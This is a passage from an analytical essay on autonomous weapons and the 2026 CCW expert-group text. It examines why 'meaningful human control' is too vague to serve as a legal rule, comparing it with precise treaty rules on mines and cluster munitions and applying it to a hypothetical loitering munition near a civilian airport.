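# Turning meaningful human control into an international norm: what shared operationalisation would require

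## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting and the phrase "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep more than nominal control over how weapons use force. Diplomats, armed forces and campaigners have used the phrase since 2013 to frame discussion of autonomous weapons, which, once a person has activated them, find and attack targets. Most governments in that discussion accept that people must keep some control, but they disagree about what that requires in a given attack. The phrase does not specify how much control is enough.

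Much of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the expert group) drafted a set of elements for a possible instrument from 2024 to 2026 and adopted it by consensus in September 2026. The elements are not binding, and the group did not decide whether any eventual instrument should be.

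### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. It need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer. Not every military drone is autonomous, since a remote pilot may make all the decisions about targets and force.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, is a clear example. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The user can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems. It dives at the emitter once a match is confirmed, and breaks off if the radar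 stops emitting. Before launch, people have judged that active enemy radars are military objectives, compiled the library, set how close a match must be and chosen the area. At launch they still do not know which radar the munition will strike, or when.

The stored signatures are a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that causes an autonomous weapon to apply force. According to Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, any system that finds and strikes targets on its own must have one (*Target profiles*, 2020). A profile consists of things a sensor can register, such as a radio frequency or the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle. An object that fits the profile may not be a lawful target, or may not be what the user had in mind.

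A weapon's autonomy depends on its use as well as its design. If an operator picks out one tank and fires a tank-recognising missile at it, the United States military classes the missile as semi-autonomous. If the operator fires the same missile to loiter over an area and attack any tank it detects, the military may class it as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarises the American category of semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" selected by an operator. Very similar wording appeared in the Geneva text, and delegations spent much of the final session arguing over it.

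### The characterisation in the agreed elements

The Geneva texts speak of lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Paragraph 25 of the expert group's final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), characterises such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and it must be able to do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

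All three verbs have to apply. The group took time to settle this. The November 2024 draft, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduced, had "identify and/or select". The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December.

On the last day of the session the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of his statement is machine-made and unofficial, so its wording may be inexact, but its meaning is clear. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters; the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. A state therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the characterisation by calling it a defensive system or a pilot's aid if the weapon can find, choose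 and strike a target on its own.

States compromised over lethality. In the 1 September transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel and Greece wanted the opening of the paragraph to mention lethal force. Denmark replied that international humanitarian law has no criterion of lethality, and Belgium worried about excluding cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones. The opening now mentions loss of life, and subparagraph (b) deals with uses that kill nobody. The chair recorded that the two form a package and that any system with the capability falls within the characterisation when someone uses it.

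Sari raises a different concern about the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which he reads as meaning that the weapon needs them to work. A missile battery may receive data from a military weather station, but it can fire without them, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. The chair held that the new words convey the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, different nodes may detect targets on different days, and each is at least *capable* of contributing to an attack. Taken literally, the paragraph might oblige states to review ordinary sensors as parts of a weapon. This is a real problem for networks, but it hardly affects a self-contained munition such as the Harpy.

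Subparagraph (a) deals with the choices people make in advance. A system stays within the characterisation if people have fixed only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside if the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair explained that a particular formation identified by the personnel, for example, is a specific group, but a category or class within which the system works out which objects to strike is not. The Harpy, with its library of radars, therefore remains a LAWS.

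The line is less sharp than it sounds, because a machine may also choose within a group. The American think tank CNAS (2021) describes an army missile designed to release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles that people have selected. Each submunition then picks its own vehicle. On the chair's reading, that weapon falls outside the characterisation as long as people have identified the group. Bangladesh had objected to this and wanted the text to say "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine every member. By other delegations' accounts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had suggested the same word order. Norway accepted the idea of a group but read it narrowly. One convoy moving down one road would qualify, while three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not. The chair's statement does not settle Norway's second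 case.

He called the whole paragraph a working characterisation, and subparagraph (c) allows it to be changed. The ICRC (2026) had described the July draft as "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

### When the radio link fails

The paragraph can be tested against a common kind of attack. A pilot flying a drone by radio sees an artillery piece on the screen, marks it and orders the attack. Jamming then cuts the link, so nobody can intervene as the drone's own guidance carries it into the gun.

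On the chair's reading, the characterisation does not cover this attack, because the pilot determined the specific target. The failure of the link changes who steers the drone but not the choice of target. Israel had made a similar argument on 1 September, saying that what matters is who determines the target, and that when a person does so, the critical judgement has already taken place.

A small change in the software can bring the attack within the characterisation. Suppose smoke hides the gun, and the guidance system starts to search for anything that matches the profile of an artillery piece. It may find the same gun, another one, or a piece of farm machinery. The attack is now covered because the system picks its target from a class of objects. A drone with this search function has the capability on every flight, whether or not the link ever fails. Since the characterisation depends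 on capability, a state examining the drone before buying it would seem bound to treat it as a LAWS, even though a pilot's choice may exclude a particular attack. The paragraph combines a test of what a system can do with an exclusion that depends on what people did on one occasion, and the two can give different results for weapons with several modes.

According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates after the human choice, and called the exclusion a loophole. A few seconds of unguided flight make little difference, but an hour spent trailing a marked vehicle into a town can make a large one. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people also determined the moment and circumstances of the engagement. Singapore answered that no one can determine circumstances such as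 a change in the weather or the enemy's reaction, and suggested that users should take the anticipated circumstances into account. China objected that weapons with passive triggers have existed since the First World War and their users never know the moment of engagement, so a timing condition would cover many weapons that nobody regards as autonomous. When the chair explained the exclusion on the final day, he referred only to who had determined the targets.

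### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every weapon, so an attack that falls outside the characterisation is still subject to it. Three IHL rules dominate the debate on autonomy.

The rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and to call off the attack if it proves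 unlawful.

Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules in detail. Some states that matter in the debate, including Türkiye, are not parties to it. Article 36 requires parties to examine whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, a process known as legal review.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, records that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A machine can follow instructions that resemble a legal rule, such as to strike only a certain heat pattern, but the commander must judge whether an attack based on those instructions will be lawful.

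An autonomous weapon makes that judgement harder because the duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack. One can easily establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but Sari remarks that this does not settle whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A person who picks the target can check it before firing, whereas a person who launches a Harpy has no particular radar to check yet, and the weapon matches the signal to its library in flight. Lawyers dispute whether the people responsible may leave that step to a machine, and under what conditions.

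### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW prohibits or restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It consists of a general convention and separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of another protocol.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one party's determined objection can stop a proposal that all the others support. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 70 parties, a majority, favour moving to negotiations on binding rules, but they cannot do so under the convention without consensus.

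The drafting of September 2026 shows how the rule works in practice. The December draft had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented a new version on 3 September and explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He took the paragraph out and told the 128 that the report was "what we collectively can agree to".

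Other provisions were removed in the last two days. Human Rights Watch says these included references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It holds Russia and the United States among those responsible. In the Reuters article *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the text had been substantially diluted in the final hours.

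Some delegations also attached conditions to their consent. Türkiye said it was ready to join on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. Consensus of this kind is good evidence that no state was willing to block the wording, but much weaker evidence that all states read it the same way.

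In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed guiding principles that the expert group had largely drawn up the previous year. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises them as affirming that IHL continues to apply to these weapons and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on their use. Under a principle added in 2019, the interaction between human and machine should ensure that any use complies with international law, but the principles do not specify what form this interaction should take.

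### Where the phrase came from

The non-governmental organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the provision on legal review, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". A 2013 policy paper on the British approach to unmanned systems brought it into wider use. The paper called on the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks".

Three years later, in a background paper for the CCW's meeting of experts, Article 36 set out its reasoning from two premises. The first was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second was that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without any clear awareness of what is happening, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. If both premises hold, some human control is necessary and it has to reach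 a certain threshold, which Article 36 chose to call "meaningful". It conceded that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have served a similar purpose and been just as vague until someone defined the control required.

The words "over individual attacks" tied the demand to IHL, which requires people to make legal judgements about each attack. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as an attack. If one activation could cover a whole region for weeks, a single judgement at the start would replace the many that commanders now have to make, and the law would no longer effectively constrain what happens locally.

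The phrase spread quickly and was already a term of art in the CCW discussions by May 2014, as Masoud Zamani of the University of British Columbia recounts in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). Artificial intelligence researchers used it in an open letter, and a number of states adopted it in their statements.

The phrase's openness had much to do with this. Article 36 offered it as a way to structure a debate that was still unsettled. People who disagreed about what future weapons would be able to do could still discuss what they wanted humans to keep doing. Campaigners hoping for a ban could endorse the phrase alongside governments, which did not have to give up any weapon they owned to do so.

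The same openness caused trouble from the start. Zamani notes that the 2013 paper used the phrase in two ways within two pages. The phrase first appeared as something the government should commit to and spell out, much like a legal requirement on the conduct of attacks, and then as a test for identifying the fully autonomous weapons that Britain should undertake not to develop. States have since used it in both ways, although a standard for conduct and a definition of a forbidden weapon are different instruments. The Geneva drafts have moved to other wording, such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in December 2025.

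### Chronology

- 2013: Article 36's phrase appears in the paper on British policy. The CCW's parties agree to hold informal talks on LAWS.
- 2014–2016: Three informal meetings of experts take place in Geneva.
- 2016: The CCW's Fifth Review Conference sets up the expert group, which first meets in 2017.
- 2019: The parties endorse the guiding principles.
- 2023: The parties instruct the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for a binding treaty by 2026, a call recorded in UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page of the UN disarmament office.
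- 2024–2026: The chair circulates successive drafts, known as the rolling text.
- 4 September 2026: The expert group adopts the agreed elements by consensus. The chair has stopped the clock, and the session in fact ends in the early hours of 5 September.
- November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference extends the group's work through 2027 and 2028 and leaves the legal form of an instrument undecided.

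## Why an agreed phrase is not yet a legal rule

States that want a binding rule could simply write "meaningful human control" into a treaty. The argument that they should not do so yet has three premises:

1. People bound by a legal rule must be able to learn what it requires of them, and others must be able to judge whether they have broken it.
2. "Meaningful human control" does not make this possible, because states that endorse the phrase reach different verdicts on the same weapon.
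3. Courts, state practice and national weapons reviews are unlikely to settle the meaning soon.

If all of this is true, states first need a shared operational account of what people must do, what they must be able to do and what limits they must observe.

One can test the precision of such an account by asking whether independent reviewers would judge the same case alike. Suppose two teams of military lawyers from different countries receive the same file on an attack, covering the weapon, its target profile, the area, the orders and what the commander knew. Each team decides separately whether people had enough control. Some disagreement in close cases is tolerable, as it is elsewhere in law. But if one team clears the attack, the other condemns it, and neither can name a fact or factor on which they differ, the text contains very little they can apply. Passing the test would show only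 that the text is clear, since reviewers can agree on a bad standard. Officers trained in the same alliance may also agree out of habit.

### Open standards in the law of war

International humanitarian law already contains rules that nobody can apply by measurement. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are excessive for destroying a bridge, and two conscientious commanders could disagree. If lawyers accept this imprecision in the rule of proportionality, it is not obvious why they should demand more precision from a rule on human control.

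Proportionality does settle a good deal, though. Both commanders have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. They disagree about how much weight to give the harm and advantage that both have identified.

The duty to take feasible precautions works in a similar way. The CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. It lists some of those circumstances: the effect of a minefield on local civilians for as long as it exists, protective measures such as fences and warning signs, the availability of alternatives, and military requirements. This definition doesn't establish exactly how much fencing is enough, but an officer who never considered the civilians living nearby has plainly broken the rule.

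"Meaningful human control" does not specify what must be weighed, whereas proportionality leaves only the weighing open. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, asked whether the control is over the technology or over the wider situation in which people use it, and how much of it engineers can program in advance. Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, raised the question of rank. An officer who writes the rules of engagement, another who orders a particular attack and a soldier who carries it out all control something, and the phrase does not specify whose control counts.

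Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, draws a more favourable comparison with the existing legal bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause superfluous injury. Both bans are clear at the extremes and leave room for good-faith disagreement in between. Campaigners argued, for instance, that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they are inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such.

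Her example also shows the limits of an open standard. The general prohibition did not end the argument about mines, and states turned to the more specific technical requirements of 1996 and, for those willing to go further, the complete ban of 1997. Still, she has a point about the first premise, since a rule need not give one answer in every case. But it must identify what the person applying it has to consider, and the phrase has difficulty meeting even this weaker requirement.

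### Two weapons rules that use figures

The 1996 requirements for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines show how exact a weapons rule can be. An army scatters these mines by artillery, rocket, mortar or aircraft instead of laying them by hand. Article 6 of *Amended Protocol II* prohibits their use unless they comply with the protocol's Technical Annex.

Under the annex, manufacturers must design and build the mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it when a component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. The two features together must ensure that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

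If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain intact after 30 days, and up to 10 may still function after 120. If 1,000 miss the first deadline and none self-destructs later, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99 per cent. Engineers can test a sample to see whether a design performs this well without knowing who will lay the mines or why.

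States that could not comply at once could declare, when they consented to the protocol, that they would defer compliance for existing mines for up to nine years from its entry into force. During that time, their remotely delivered anti-personnel mines still had to meet either the self-destruction or the self-deactivation requirement.

A rule about cluster munitions is even simpler to apply. A cluster munition releases explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, and parties to the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) undertake never to use one. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all five of these characteristics:

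- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A shell with nine five-kilogram submunitions, all with the required sensors and electronics, is exempt from the ban. It would be banned if it had a tenth submunition, if each submunition weighed exactly four kilograms, or if the maker replaced the electronic self-destruction mechanism with a mechanical one. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) adopts the criteria almost unchanged, though it groups them differently and omits the treaty's opening words about avoiding indiscriminate area effects and the risks of unexploded submunitions.

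The third criterion is awkward for anyone who wants to use this treaty as a model for autonomous weapons, because it counts in a weapon's favour that its submunitions find their own targets. The American missile whose six submunitions each pick out an armoured vehicle has few enough submunitions and seems to meet the requirement of a single target object. Whether it is exempt then depends on weight and electronics. The negotiators were trying to prevent unexploded remnants and explosions over wide areas, and a submunition that homes in on one vehicle helps prevent both.

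Precision also made wide agreement harder. States negotiated the convention outside the CCW, in a process that several major military powers did not join. The CCW's parties spent nearly seven weeks on cluster munitions in 2008 without agreeing on a text.

### Why human control is harder to specify

The proportion of mines that destroy themselves is a property of the mines, but control also depends on the people using a weapon and where they use it. Article 36 argued in its 2016 background paper that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less control. It added that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area of land. A single limit in square kilometres would therefore be needlessly strict for some attacks at sea or far too loose in a town.

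There is also no natural point at which control ends. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a group. This might be reasonable if the vehicles are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. But if the group spreads over a wider area that the commander knows less about, at some point nobody could make a reasonable legal assessment of the attack. Existing law does not identify that point. States could set a numerical limit, but they would have to defend it as a choice.

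More fundamentally, states have not agreed on what the rule is for. Old mines kill civilians after the fighting has moved on, so it makes sense to regulate how long they last and how often their safety features fail. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) found several concerns behind the demand for human control. Advocates wanted someone to be accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target and people to remain morally responsible for killing. They also worried that a weapon might attack many wrong targets after a malfunction.

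These concerns can lead to different tests. If the aim is accountability, it may be enough that a named officer authorises the launch and answers for it, even if she understands little about the software. If the aim is to prevent runaway attacks, a reliable weapon with a short range and one warhead may be acceptable even if nobody deliberates over its target. If people must make the moral decision themselves, neither arrangement is obviously adequate. Negotiators need to decide which of these aims they are pursuing, or how to combine them, before they can sensibly choose what to measure.

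Horowitz and Scharre also describe a disagreement about what the principle adds to existing law. On one view, it is a guide to designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the law. On the other, it is a separate requirement, so a weapon that could comply with every existing rule would still be illegal without meaningful human control. Reviewers who start from these two views could agree on all the facts of an attack and still reach opposite conclusions.

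A rule on autonomous weapons could still combine figures with terms left to judgement. Article 5 of *Amended Protocol II* does this for human supervision of a weapon that goes off by itself. It lets soldiers leave the area unfenced for up to 72 hours when they use certain mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. The mines must be in immediate proximity to the unit that placed them, and military personnel must monitor the area to keep civilians out. The article sets the time limit in hours but leaves "monitored" and "immediate proximity" to judgement.

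### Different verdicts on the same weapon

Crootof uses imaginary states to illustrate the range of ways to interpret meaningful human control. One thinks it requires a person's informed approval of each possible action of the weapon. Another is satisfied if an operator can watch and veto what the weapon does. A third thinks people exercise enough control by programming the weapon.

States could all sincerely support meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a particular weapon allows it. The Harpy, for example, is a munition that searches an area for enemy radars. A state that insists on human approval of each strike would reject it, because nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. A state that relies on supervision would ask whether an operator can follow the munition and stop it. A state that accepts programming as control would consider the library of radar signatures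 and the settings sufficient.

Crootof's states are invented, so they prove only that such disagreement is possible. She does cite real statements near both ends of the range. Thomas Nash of Article 36 told the CCW's 2014 meeting that the principle can be seen to require deliberative moral reasoning by human beings over individual attacks. She also cites an account of the same meeting in which an American delegate implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, since they are responsible for programming them. These remarks are not legal reviews of a particular weapon, so the second premise, that states do reach different verdicts, goes a little beyond the evidence. It seems safe to infer that they would.

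People can disagree about how "meaningful human control" applies even to ordinary bombing. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, follows an F-16 pilot ordered to strike a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. It draws on research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian damage, a recommended choice of weapon, an aim point and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound but typically does not see it because of the weather. The onboard computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses the switch, and each bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather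 intelligence about the compound or carry out a legal analysis during the flight.

Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. Pressing a switch when a computer suggests it hardly looks like an informed decision. But the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and may have enough information to be confident that the strike is lawful. The disagreement does not arise from autonomy, since people chose the specific target and the mission would therefore fall outside the characterisation that the expert group adopted in 2026.

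She concludes that people are asking the wrong question, because they look at the operator and the moment of release, while the important decisions were made earlier and elsewhere in the organisation. She prefers to speak of distributed control, and in her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* she argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Her argument is a serious warning for anyone drafting an operational account, because a definition built around the person who releases the weapon could pass the reviewers' test and still miss most of the decisions that make an attack lawful or unlawful.

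If the F-16 pilot turns out to lack meaningful control, either a routine kind of mission is unacceptable or something is wrong with the standard. In a shorter version of their paper for Just Security, Horowitz and Scharre blame the standard. They argue that a definition which rules out large classes of weapons that armed forces have used for decades without controversy must have missed what is new about autonomy. Roff and Moyes leave the question open and ask how far current practice should shape expectations for the future. Much of the later dispute about particular standards depends on the answer, because a reviewer who takes existing practice as the benchmark will approve many things that other reviewers will not.

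### The case for leaving the phrase open

The promoters of "meaningful human control" left the phrase vague on purpose. Article 36 thought that critics who dwelt on the word "meaningful" had missed this, and suspected that some of them were officials uneasy about a formula that no state had come up with. Roff and Moyes explain that the details were left open to encourage conversation and agreement. They then set out to supply some, because they thought it was time.

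This is a weak objection to the second premise because it concedes that the phrase leaves the standard unsettled. But it does change how one should think about the remedy. Roff and Moyes expect the choice of where to set the standard to be political and not purely technical. If they are right, states have to negotiate the correct amount of control, because experts cannot discover it by analysing the wording more carefully. The phrase gives states a common subject to negotiate.

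Crootof makes a broader case for imprecision. International law depends on the consent of states, which often find it easier to accept a general principle and argue about its content later. For example, they could agree that everyone has a right to life while holding different positions on abortion and capital punishment. She thinks flexible terms are especially useful for new weapons, because they can exclude extreme developments while allowing interpretations to adapt. Lawyers, engineers, soldiers and philosophers can all contribute to those interpretations.

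Governments may mistake agreement on words for agreement on conduct. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They thought it might appear to resolve the problems of autonomy while only shifting the argument to the meaning of "meaningful". At worst, they thought, an undefined term could lead to bad policy once it became part of international discussions. In its April statement to the CCW, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

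Several states at the 2015 meeting of experts found the concept of meaningful human control "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report, which Crootof quotes. The report also records the view that the concept might be useful as policy but should not become a legal criterion, because it could make existing targeting law more ambiguous.

Crootof shares some of this worry. Her remedy, the "floor" of her title, is that nobody should interpret meaningful human control in a way that conflicts with distinction, proportionality or precautions. She imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a pilot on board. The bomber may seem to offer more human control, but the munition may be more accurate, need less explosive force and keep the attacker's own personnel out of danger. She would reject any reading of the principle that led the commander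 to choose the bomber at the cost of more deaths.

Crootof's proposal is sensible, and it makes an open phrase less dangerous, but it does not make the phrase much more definite. It mainly restrains people who want strict control. A state that regards good programming as sufficient could follow all three rules, or at least claim to, and still hold that nobody needs to supervise the weapon. Reviewers could not use the rules to decide whether that state is right about control.

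She also raises a problem for the operational account itself. If states agree that operators must make informed decisions on sufficient information, they will next argue about what "informed" and "sufficient" mean. More detail does not remove all vagueness, but it can make a disagreement more manageable. Reviewers who dispute whether a commander had sufficient information about civilians in the target area at least know what evidence to look for, which they may not if they dispute whether the control was meaningful.

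### Is human control already customary law?

This would matter less if customary international law already contained a rule, because custom can bind states that have signed no treaty on the subject. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it.

Crootof reports that, because so many states supported meaningful human control and so few opposed it, some people had concluded that it was already binding custom, either as a new norm or as an old one that the debate had exposed. As an example, she cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote of "an emerging norm" on meaningful human control over targeting and the use of violent force. That is a more cautious claim than saying that the norm is already binding.

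She replies that gaining broad support for the principle meant giving up any consensus on what it requires. She does not go through the legal tests for custom, but an example shows how her objection weakens the claim. Suppose one state demands human approval of every strike and another accepts programming as control. Both would condemn only the weapons that the more permissive state rejects. Since people program every autonomous weapon, that may be almost none, so even if a custom exists, it might forbid very little.

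The claim that states did not oppose the principle has also become harder to defend. The 2015 report already recorded sceptics. By 2024 the United States was telling the UN Secretary-General that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real challenges, as Zamani notes in his article for the Lieber Institute. In September 2026 Türkiye insisted that the agreed elements go no further than existing IHL. Statements like these are hard to reconcile with general acceptance of a new legal duty.

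Past human control of weapons does not prove that the debate exposed an old legal rule. Horowitz and Scharre describe the argument that human control was always implicit in the law and never needed stating, because nobody could use force without it. But if armies had no alternative, their practice does not show that states felt legally obliged to keep humans in control. Human control was also not universal, since a mine explodes without anyone choosing its victim. Human Rights Watch (2016) pointed out that disarmament law prohibits several weapons that lack human control, and offered those prohibitions as models. They are better evidence that states can regulate such weapons by treaty than that a general customary rule already covers them.

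### Who could supply the content, and when

The last premise is a prediction and is less secure than the other two. Still, courts may have few chances to help. Crootof describes an operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, which then does something unpredictable and seriously violates IHL. She argues that if nobody acted wilfully, nobody is liable under current international criminal law. A criminal court then could not convict anyone and would have little occasion to explain how much control the operator should have had.

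She is more hopeful about national legal reviews, because if states ask in each review whether people could meaningfully control the new weapon, their answers will gradually give content to the principle. Zamani likewise thinks the concept works better as a framework for reviews, design standards and safeguards than as a test for battlefield decisions, though he also wants states to make it well defined and enforceable.

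Reviews can only produce a shared meaning if states can compare them. A government that equates programming with control will approve weapons on that basis, while its neighbour applies a stricter reading, and after ten years there may be two established practices instead of one. Roff and Moyes observe that much of what people know about the capabilities of these weapons is classified or speculative, which makes comparison harder. Article 36 also objected that if autonomy stretches the legal notion of an attack, reviewers will be applying a test that the weapon under review has helped to loosen.

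At the 2016 meeting of experts, states again supported meaningful human control but disagreed about what it entailed. By 2024, discussion had added some substance, as states' submissions to the Secretary-General had produced a list of abilities that people should retain. But in 2025 Zamani still found no clear and enforceable standard. One item on the list is the ability to exercise judgement "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Zamani asks whether this refers to existing rules or new ones, which the list leaves unclear.

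The history of mines gives some reason for pessimism. *Amended Protocol II* sets no figures for remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanisms and a back-up only "to the extent feasible". The aim is for a mine to stop working once it has no military purpose. About ten years later, a coordinator's paper from CCW talks on these mines, kept by UNODA, still listed detectability and active life as the most controversial issues. This is one case, and states had strong military reasons to disagree, but they also have such reasons in the case of autonomous weapons.

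Campaigners could answer that a treaty is the best way to get the missing detail. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that a new treaty would clarify existing law, help to end disputes about interpretation and promote consistency. Human Rights Watch explained elsewhere that the campaign it coordinates wanted a treaty to preserve meaningful human control, with the exact language left to negotiation. This is a good objection to the view that states must finish an operational account before they start negotiating, but a much weaker one to the view that they need an account before they adopt a binding rule, because the negotiators could write it.

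*Amended Protocol II* offers a possible model. Its main articles state the obligations, and its Technical Annex supplies many of the details. But states accepted both together as one text, and the nine-year deferral gave them time to comply with figures they had already seen. If a treaty required meaningful human control and left the annex for later, states would have to accept an obligation before they knew its extent, and the least willing among them could hold up the annex.

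Defining meaningful human control early also has risks. Manufacturers can design to a fixed threshold, and engineers may find ways around a rule written for the sensors and software of 2028. The definition may also be weak from the start, because a text negotiated by consensus, as the agreed elements were, could lose as much in its final days as they did. States can reduce the risk that the definition becomes outdated by agreeing to review it, as the parties to the mines protocol do at annual conferences. A weak definition is harder to fix, because any state that likes it can block a stronger one. But if states define nothing, each government applies its own reading, and the most permissive reading may be weaker than anything the group would have agreed.

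## Published accounts of what human control consists of

Since 2013, lawyers, philosophers, engineers and military researchers have tried to work out what human control consists of. Several list what a commander must know and do. Others focus on how the weapon behaves, on the organisation that prepares it, or on how people and machines divide the work. These accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same attack, as a hypothetical case shows.

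### An anti-radar munition over a civilian airport

An army plans to fly helicopters across a district defended by an air-defence battery. The battery moves several times a day, so nobody knows exactly where its radars are. The commander launches a loitering munition similar to the Harpy, which will search the district for two hours. It carries one warhead and a library of signatures from the enemy's military radars. It has no data link, so after launch nobody can watch it, redirect it or call it back.

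The district also contains an airport. Its radar serves only civilian flights and is therefore a civilian object, but the radar's signal resembles one of the signatures in the library. In trials, the munition mistook radars of this type for military ones on one pass in 200. The commander has trained on the weapon, knows about the airport and has read the trial report. She leaves the airport inside the search area because the battery may hide beside it.

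If the munition passes the airport every ten minutes, it makes 12 passes in two hours. If its errors are independent and it finds nothing else to attack, the chance that it strikes the airport radar is 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6 per cent. A half-hour flight with three passes would reduce the chance to about 1.5 per cent. But the errors may not be independent. If reflections from a hangar cause the confusion, the munition may make the same mistake on every pass.

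Lawyers might find this launch unlawful under the existing rule on precautions, because the commander could have excluded the airport. The accounts of human control are instead about whether she or anyone else had enough control over what the munition did.

### What the commander knows and does

The oldest list comes from Article 36's 2013 paper. As Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, summarises it for the Modern War Institute, the people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing any specific object as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

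The commander took a positive action when she launched the munition, and she can answer for it, but at that point there was no specific object for her to have information about. Trabucco also takes the positive action to mean that an operator authorises each engagement, and the launch does not meet that requirement either. Trabucco accepts that a person who authorises the engagement has control, but objects that requiring this authorisation defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon.

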